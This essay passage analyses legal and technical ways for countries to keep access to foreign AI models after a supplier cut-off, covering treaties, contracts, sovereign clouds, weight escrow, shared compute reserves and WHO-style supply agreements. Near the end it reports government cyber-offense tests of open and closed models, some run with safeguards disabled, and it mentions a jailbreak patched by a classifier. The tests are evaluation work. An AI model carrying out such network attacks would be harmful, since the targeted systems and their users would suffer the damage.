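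Arbitrators may award part of the loss where a treaty's exception is narrower. In 2011 India cancelled a satellite contract, partly because it wanted the radio spectrum for its armed forces. In 2016 a tribunal accepted the security defence for the 60% of the spectrum set aside for the military, but held India liable for the rest. A similar tribunal might treat an AI model's dangerous abilities separately from its routine office work, if the recipient could find a treaty that let it bring the claim.

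The recipient's most direct claim is under its contract, but that claim is against the company. Hosted-service terms commonly let the provider suspend service to comply with the law, and many legal systems excuse a party whose performance has become illegal. The terms also usually cap damages. If the cap is one year's fees, a ministry that pays $5 million a year and loses $50 million in a cut-off can recover at most a tenth of its loss. After the directive of June 2026, an Anthropic customer would probably have had a fair claim to a refund for the weeks without service and little else.

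The company's defence is weaker if nobody ordered it to stop service. Telekom Deutschland ended its contracts with the German branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian bank, after the United States restored sanctions in 2018. An EU law forbids European companies to comply with some of those sanctions. In 2021 the EU's top court held that the law applied even without a direct American order, and that a German court could annul the termination unless doing so would burden the company disproportionately. The law might help a European customer of a European provider, but an American developer would face penalties from its own government for obeying it.

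A recipient could sue the American government, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export-control decisions from most of the usual court review of agency action. The recipient could still argue that the government had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

### Why a treaty may miss the firm

An access treaty would bind the supplier's government, while a private company runs the service. Under international law, a state is generally responsible for its own orders but not for a company's independent decisions. If the government orders a cut-off, it can claim the security exception, and the company can say it had to obey. If the company stops serving a country for commercial reasons, the supplier's government can say it broke no promise.

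Informal requests make responsibility harder to establish. If an access treaty had covered Britain's testers in September 2026, Britain would first have had to prove that the White House made the request and that the request caused the companies to act.

The treaty could close part of this gap by requiring the government to keep the service available whatever the company wants, through a law, a purchase or a substitute provider. The Chemical Weapons Convention takes this approach to restrictions, requiring members to pass laws that bind people and companies on their territory. A government could also have the company sign a contract with the recipient, giving the recipient a claim that does not depend on the treaty.

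### Enforcement or coercion

Those who see the power to cut off access as a means of enforcement argue that every other penalty comes too late. The first UN sanctions on North Korea came thirteen years after the first finding that it had violated its safeguards agreement, and a supplier that had to wait for the Security Council would wait about as long.

Critics answer that the supplier is judging its own case and can use the same power for unrelated ends. The UN General Assembly regularly condemns "unilateral coercive measures", over the opposition of the United States and most European countries. General international law gives the critics limited support. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held that the US trade embargo did not violate the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs. A supplier that has promised nothing may usually stop selling,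 so the recipient's legal protection comes almost entirely from the guarantee.

The reason for a cut-off is a better guide than its severity to whether a supplier is enforcing the bargain or using access as leverage. A supplier is enforcing the bargain if it names a breach of the agreed safeguards, responds in proportion and restores access once the recipient has corrected the breach. It is using access as leverage if it demands a trade concession or safeguards the recipient never accepted. The Tarapur cut-off looks more like leverage, since Congress wanted inspection of plants that the 1963 agreement did not cover. The June 2026 directive fits neither description, because the United States accused no recipient of a breach.

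Governments could let the supplier, a political body, inspectors or arbitrators decide whether a party has broken the bargain and how to respond. The supplier would be fastest but has an interest in the result. A political body has more authority, but its members protect their allies, as the votes on Iran show. Inspectors are best placed to establish the facts. Carlson reasonably argues that they should investigate any plausible explanation from the state and find diversion only if it is more likely than not. Whether a breach justifies cutting off a country's hospitals from AI is a different kind of question, which arbitrators would probably answer more fairly, though slowly.

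Snapback suggests a way to combine speed with outside judgment. The supplier could suspend access at once, but the suspension would end after thirty days unless inspectors and a neutral panel had confirmed the breach, so a delayed review would hurt the supplier. The recipient could still lose up to a month of service over a false accusation and would need compensation. The supplier would also have to show the panel its evidence, which a government relying on secret intelligence may refuse to do.

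## Ways to make access harder to revoke

Legal remedies mostly arrive months or years after a service has stopped. A recipient can also prepare beforehand, by making access harder for the supplier to withdraw or by limiting the damage if it is withdrawn. Many of these preparations weaken the safeguards, because arrangements that protect a compliant recipient from being cut off will often also protect a recipient that violates them.

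### Local hosting

A sovereign cloud is a cloud service that keeps its data centres, staff and operating company in the customer's own country or region, under local law. In Germany and France, for example, local companies run the sovereign clouds Delos and Bleu on Microsoft's technology. A data embassy is a data centre abroad that the host country treats somewhat like an embassy. Estonia keeps copies of important government databases in Luxembourg, and under a 2017 agreement Luxembourg's authorities may not enter the premises without Estonia's permission.

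Estonia could use those copies after an invasion or a cyberattack because it owns the databases. But neither a sovereign cloud nor a data embassy gives a government any right to keep using an AI model that belongs to a foreign company.

| | Ordinary hosted service | Sovereign cloud on foreign technology | Disconnected machines that the customer owns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the building and data | Foreign cloud company | Local operator | Customer |
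| Who controls the model | Developer or foreign cloud company | Usually still the developer or foreign cloud company | Customer, within the licence terms |
| Who controls software updates | Foreign companies | Foreign companies | Foreign companies supply them; the customer decides whether to install them |
| Who grants export permission | Supplier's government | Supplier's government | Supplier's government, for updates and new models |

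A ministry that moves to a sovereign cloud changes only the first row. The move protects the ministry from a foreign demand for its files and from a local operator's competitors, but not from an export order that covers the model.

Microsoft has gone further than most suppliers to reassure its customers. In April 2025 it promised to fight in court any order to suspend its European cloud. In case it lost, it planned to store computer code in Switzerland for European partners to use, according to Fortune, and to give them the legal rights they needed to use it, according to The Stack. *One year on* (Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, 2026) reports that Microsoft has since written the promise to litigate into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission. It has also formed a partnership with Delos to keep customers' services running in a crisis. European residents must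 approve and monitor any remote access by Microsoft engineers to systems that hold European customers' data. According to Microsoft, an Irish company owns all its data-centre entities in Europe, and a board of European nationals has overseen their operation since June 2025.

The Irish company still has an American parent that must obey American orders. A lawsuit keeps the service running only if a judge suspends the order while the case continues. The Swiss repository is more useful, since Washington could not easily recall code that European partners already had the right to use. But the partners would need engineers who understood the code, and would have to write their own security fixes from then on. The code Microsoft promised might keep email and storage running, but it would not by itself include the weights of models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

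A ministry gets much stronger protection if it runs the model on its own disconnected machines. Microsoft now offers this for some models. Nobody can then switch the model off remotely, unless the licence requires the software to check in with the supplier or expire on a set date. The ministry has to pay for its own chips and staff, and it still won't get newer models after a cut-off.

A supplier loses most of its safeguards when customers run disconnected copies of a model. It cannot see requests or detect misuse, and it needs the customer's help to repair a fault. Anthropic dealt with the Fable 5 jailbreak by adding a classifier on its own service. If the copies had been disconnected, Anthropic would have had to ask every customer to install the classifier and trust that they had.

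### Weights in escrow

Companies that buy important software sometimes ask the developer to leave the source code with a neutral agent, who releases it if the developer goes bankrupt. A recipient could ask for the same arrangement with model weights, which would protect its access if the developer failed, retired the model or refused service for commercial reasons. The arrangement would protect against a government order to cut off access only if that government had approved both the deposit and the later release, since sending weights abroad is an export.

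The agent's location matters because the supplier's government could forbid an agent on its territory to release the weights, and the recipient could seize them from an agent on its own. A third country or an international body would be safer, though either might give in to pressure from a powerful supplier.

The parties can reduce their dependence on one agent by separating the weights from the key that decrypts them. The recipient would store the encrypted file, so nobody would have to move terabytes of data in a crisis. The developer would use a standard method to split the key into shares held by five institutions in different countries. Any three could reconstruct the key, but two would learn nothing about it. If each institution has an 80% chance of cooperating with a justified release, at least three will cooperate about 94% of the time. If a thief has a 10% chance of corrupting each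 institution, the chance of obtaining three shares is below 1%. These figures assume that the institutions act independently, but institutions in five countries closely allied with the United States might all refuse together.

Encryption protects the file only until the release. After that, the recipient could copy the weights or strip out the safeguards, unless the chips kept the weights secret. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe "model locking", in which only authorised chips can decrypt and run a model. An escrow agreement could specify chips in a data centre that inspectors visit. The hardware is not yet good enough to rely on against a determined state. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, argues that hardware could one day support verifiable international commitments about who uses a model. But it notes that even the most advanced secure systems today depend on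 dozens of components, any of which could expose the weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that protection against the most capable states could take many years. It favours keeping weights in very few places, whereas every escrow deposit adds another place.

The agreement also needs a trigger for releasing the weights that requires no interpretation. "Unjustified withdrawal" would lead to disputes about motives. A better trigger might be thirty days without service, provided that inspectors have not found the recipient in breach. Fable 5 was unavailable for nineteen days in June 2026, so a thirty-day trigger would not have released its weights. A seven-day trigger would have released them while American officials still believed that attackers could misuse the model. Suppliers will probably agree to a short trigger only for models they would not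 mind losing control of.

Such models lose their advantage quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British finding that the best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated cyberattack as the best one from eighteen months earlier. The developer would have to update the deposit with each major release to keep it near the frontier. An older copy would still have some value, because the ministry has tested its applications on that model and knows how it behaves.

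*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could back its promises about AI by placing money, assets or computing power in escrow with a third party, which would return them only if the United States kept its word. Politically feasible deposits may be too small to matter compared with the gains from powerful AI, and a fixed repayment date would weaken the signal. An aggressive United States with powerful AI might also take the assets back. One answer is to house American chips in a country where Washington has little control and let American companies use them remotely. The United States would lose nothing while it kept its promises, and the host might be able to destroy the chips if it saw an attempt to seize them.

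### A shared reserve

Governments could instead give an international body control of a reserve of computing power, and perhaps AI models, for countries that lose their supply. The obvious precedent is the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank, whose stock belongs to no supplier.

Unlike uranium, chips become outdated whether or not anyone uses them. At $31,000 each, 10,000 H100 chips would cost $310 million, about twice the budget for setting up the fuel bank and running it for at least twenty years. Replacing them every five years would cost the body $62 million a year, before buildings and electricity. To avoid leaving the chips idle, the body could let researchers in member countries use them in normal times and give priority to any country whose access was cut off.

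The fuel bank is also designed for cases where suppliers cut off one country at a time. The June 2026 order affected every foreign country at once. If fifty had claimed equal shares of this reserve, each would have received 200 chips, enough for three of the 64-chip groups Moonshot recommends for running Kimi K3. That might keep a few essential services going but could not replace commercial supply for a whole economy.

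A reserve could run open-weight models without any developer's permission, but to run closed models it would need developers to deposit weights regularly, with all the difficulties of escrow. Either way, it would need new chips every few years from the same few exporters, who might withhold them if the reserve had helped a country they were trying to isolate. The fuel bank has a similar weakness in principle, but it will have to restock only if somebody uses its fuel.

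Shared computing preserves safeguards better than most other ways to make access harder to revoke. The body operating the shared computers would run the models itself, so it could screen requests and refuse countries that had broken the rules. However, it would need someone to certify compliance, and no agency yet inspects AI the way the IAEA inspects nuclear material.

In a more ambitious version, the members would build the models too. Uppsala University (2026) argues for a multinational partnership that would guarantee its members access to the models it builds and give them influence over training. Sweden, for example, could contribute low-carbon electricity and researchers, while others contributed computing power or data. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) suggests that such countries share the cost of the initial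 training and then concentrate on areas where they don't need to match American or Chinese scale.

The partners would still depend on one another, and a member that hosted most of the chips could cut off the others' access. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* notes that it is difficult to get many states to act together. It also warns that Washington might see an independent alternative as a threat and offer individual members deals to draw them away. Members who accepted could benefit, but they would leave the others with a weaker partnership.

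### The influenza contracts

The World Health Organization (WHO) has gotten private companies to guarantee supply before. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples, complaining that companies used them to make vaccines it could not afford. WHO members responded in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which gives companies access to the viruses in exchange for a share of their products.

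A manufacturer that receives these viruses from WHO's laboratory network has to sign a contract with WHO. Under the model text, WHO's *SMTA 2*, a maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs chooses at least two of six commitments:

- donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it comes off the production line;
- reserve at least 10% of that vaccine for WHO at affordable prices;
- donate a stated number of antiviral treatments;
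- reserve a stated number of antiviral treatments at affordable prices;
- license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms;
- license it free of royalties.

WHO can negotiate the vaccine percentages between 5% and 20%. WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts* counts 15 agreements with vaccine and antiviral makers, which it says have secured about four times as much pandemic vaccine as was available during the 2009 H1N1 outbreak. The companies negotiated favorable terms. Knowledge Ecology International's *Comments on Article 10 of zero draft* (2023) found that they most often promised to donate 8% and reserve another 2%. None of the vaccine makers had agreed to license its technology, and no maker of antivirals had signed.

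These contracts avoid a weakness of access treaties by binding the company directly. They also set WHO's share as a percentage of current production, so it grows with output and WHO does not have to wait until richer buyers have received theirs. An AI developer could similarly reserve, say, 5% of the computing power it uses to run its models for an international body to allocate. The developer would want payment for keeping that capacity available. This would weaken the safeguards only slightly, because the developer would still run the service and could suspend a country for misuse as defined in the contract.

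The contracts would give much less protection if a government cut off access. WHO's model text sends disputes to binding arbitration but leaves the parties to negotiate the clauses on termination and on events outside their control. Those clauses would determine what a company owed if its government forbade delivery. In March 2021, for instance, Italy blocked a shipment of 250,000 doses of AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine to Australia. An AI contract could require a developer to pay compensation even if its own government stopped the service, but developers would either charge heavily for that risk or decline it.

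### The unfinished pandemic annex

WHO members are trying to extend this arrangement to other diseases. Under Article 12 of the 2025 Pandemic Agreement ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025), participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their current production available to WHO in a pandemic emergency, donating at least half of it and offering the rest at affordable prices. The details depend on an unfinished annex about sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them.

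Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline for the PABS annex, and the World Health Assembly then gave them another year and told them to produce legally binding contracts (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). African countries want states to keep control of their samples and raw data, and want users to accept binding obligations early. The European Union prefers a looser system built around existing laboratories and databases. It fears strict contracts from the first stage of research would slow the work and drive companies to other sources.

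Cullinan (2026) reports in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* that the EU's chief negotiator had criticised a "transactional approach". Indonesia replied that there was "nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to". After two weeks of talks in November, a Brazilian ambassador reported considerable progress on access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). The new target is the Assembly of May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

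Even a finished annex may give countries less leverage than they expect. Love (2026) argues in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* that a company can often get a pathogen elsewhere, and that nobody can reliably trace which sample led to which product. Love would impose the obligation when a company seeks approval to sell the product, because governments have real power over the company then.

This argument applies well to AI. Most recipients have nothing like a virus sample that a developer needs, but governments with large markets can require developers to guarantee continued access as a condition of selling to them. The EU or India could probably insist on this, while smaller countries would have to buy together. Other countries may have a speciality to trade. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) advises countries to find one or two strengths they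 can offer frontier companies in return for guaranteed long-term access.

### Fallbacks and the supplier's leverage

A recipient that cannot prevent a cut-off can still reduce its dependence on the supplier. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* recommends keeping some national capability below the frontier and signing several different import deals for the best models. Contracts with two American developers protect a ministry if one developer goes bankrupt or retires a model, but not if the US government orders a cut-off. Adding a supplier under another government gives more protection, but the ministry has to keep its applications working with both suppliers' models, and a deal with a Chinese supplier may endanger its access to American chips.

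Countries can build national models on existing ones. Ukraine based its own on Google's open-weight Gemma, and a Ukrainian contributor to a Tony Blair Institute report said sovereignty meant "owning the adaptation layer". India is attempting more than adapting a model. Kumar reports that its national AI programme, with a budget of more than $1 billion, had brought in over 38,000 AI chips by June 2026, and that after Washington's order the government asked its planning body to identify the remaining gaps.

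Open-weight models are the cheapest fallback and the hardest to revoke. ORF Middle East notes that DeepSeek released two V4 models with open weights in April 2026, when foreign institutions were worrying about restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos. But Woodward and Rogoyski warn that Beijing could restrict later models, for example if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests.

Open-weight models still trail the best closed ones on difficult work. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a test of Kimi K3 by British and American government institutes in July 2026. The model achieved the most serious kind of break-in on none of 41 software flaws, whereas the best closed models averaged about 20. Kimi K3 completed a whole attack on a simulated company network once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models'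 safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have seen that performance. Woodward and Rogoyski consider the gap real but narrowing. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall on the 41 flaws, against 24% for the previous best open-weight model. An open-weight model is probably good enough to summarise tax appeals, but it may not be good enough to find weaknesses in a power grid before an attacker does.

A good fallback lowers *L*, the damage that a cut-off does to the recipient. This makes it harder for the supplier to coerce the recipient, but also harder to enforce the safeguards. Suppose the recipient would lose 50 from a cut-off. To avoid one, it would accept a trade demand that made it lose 40. It would also pass up a gain of 40 from secretly reselling chips if it was sure the supplier would find out and cut it off. If a fallback reduces the damage to 20, the recipient can refuse the trade demand, but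 reselling the chips also becomes worthwhile.

The two sides can reduce this conflict by choosing what the fallback covers. A hospital's records system or a tax office's assistant could switch to a local open-weight model, while the supplier kept control of access to the strongest cyber or biological capabilities. The supplier could then punish a breach without harming patients and taxpayers, which would make its threat to cut off access more believable. It would lose leverage over routine services, where the safety case for having leverage is weakest. But the open-weight model would run without the supplier's supervision, and in the July test, Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

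### Notice and continuity in the supplier's law

The supplier's government can make its own cut-offs slower and more predictable by changing its law. The law firm Spencer Fane points out that the June 2026 letter lifting the controls on Anthropic's models reserved the right to reimpose them "should circumstances change". The letter set no criteria for doing so and offered customers no notice.

A notice rule might require the government to warn foreign customers ninety days before an ordinary restriction took effect, such as one caused by a change of export policy or a trade dispute. This would give a ministry time to test a replacement. The security risk is that a hostile customer could use the ninety days to extract as much as possible from the model. The government could limit this by capping each account's usage during the notice period and by excluding customers it had found in breach.

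Existing users could also receive longer protection than new ones. The United States did this even for customers of Huawei, which it considered a security threat. Within days of restricting exports to the company in May 2019, the Commerce Department issued a temporary licence so that American suppliers could keep supporting existing networks and phones, and it extended the licence several times, until August 2020. A similar licence for AI could let hospitals and public agencies keep using their current model while the government blocked new customers.

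A real emergency leaves no time for notice, but a law could still limit emergency orders. It could require officials to use the narrowest measure that would work, such as blocking one capability or moving users to an older model. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the June ban also shut out cyber defenders from partner countries, who might have used the models to find weaknesses before attackers did. The law could also make an order expire after fourteen days unless officials published their reasons and renewed it. The June controls lasted eighteen days, so officials would have had to do this once. An expiry date weakens safeguards less than a notice period does, because the government can still act within minutes.

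Such a law would restrain a president more than it would restrain Congress, which could repeal it, just as Congress overrode the promise of fuel for Tarapur with the 1978 Act. The law would have to cover sanctions and informal requests as well as export controls, or officials could cut off access by whichever means it left out. Foreign customers cannot vote for such a law, but American developers have influence in Washington and a reason to support it, since they would find it easier to sell long contracts abroad if their own government could not end them quickly.
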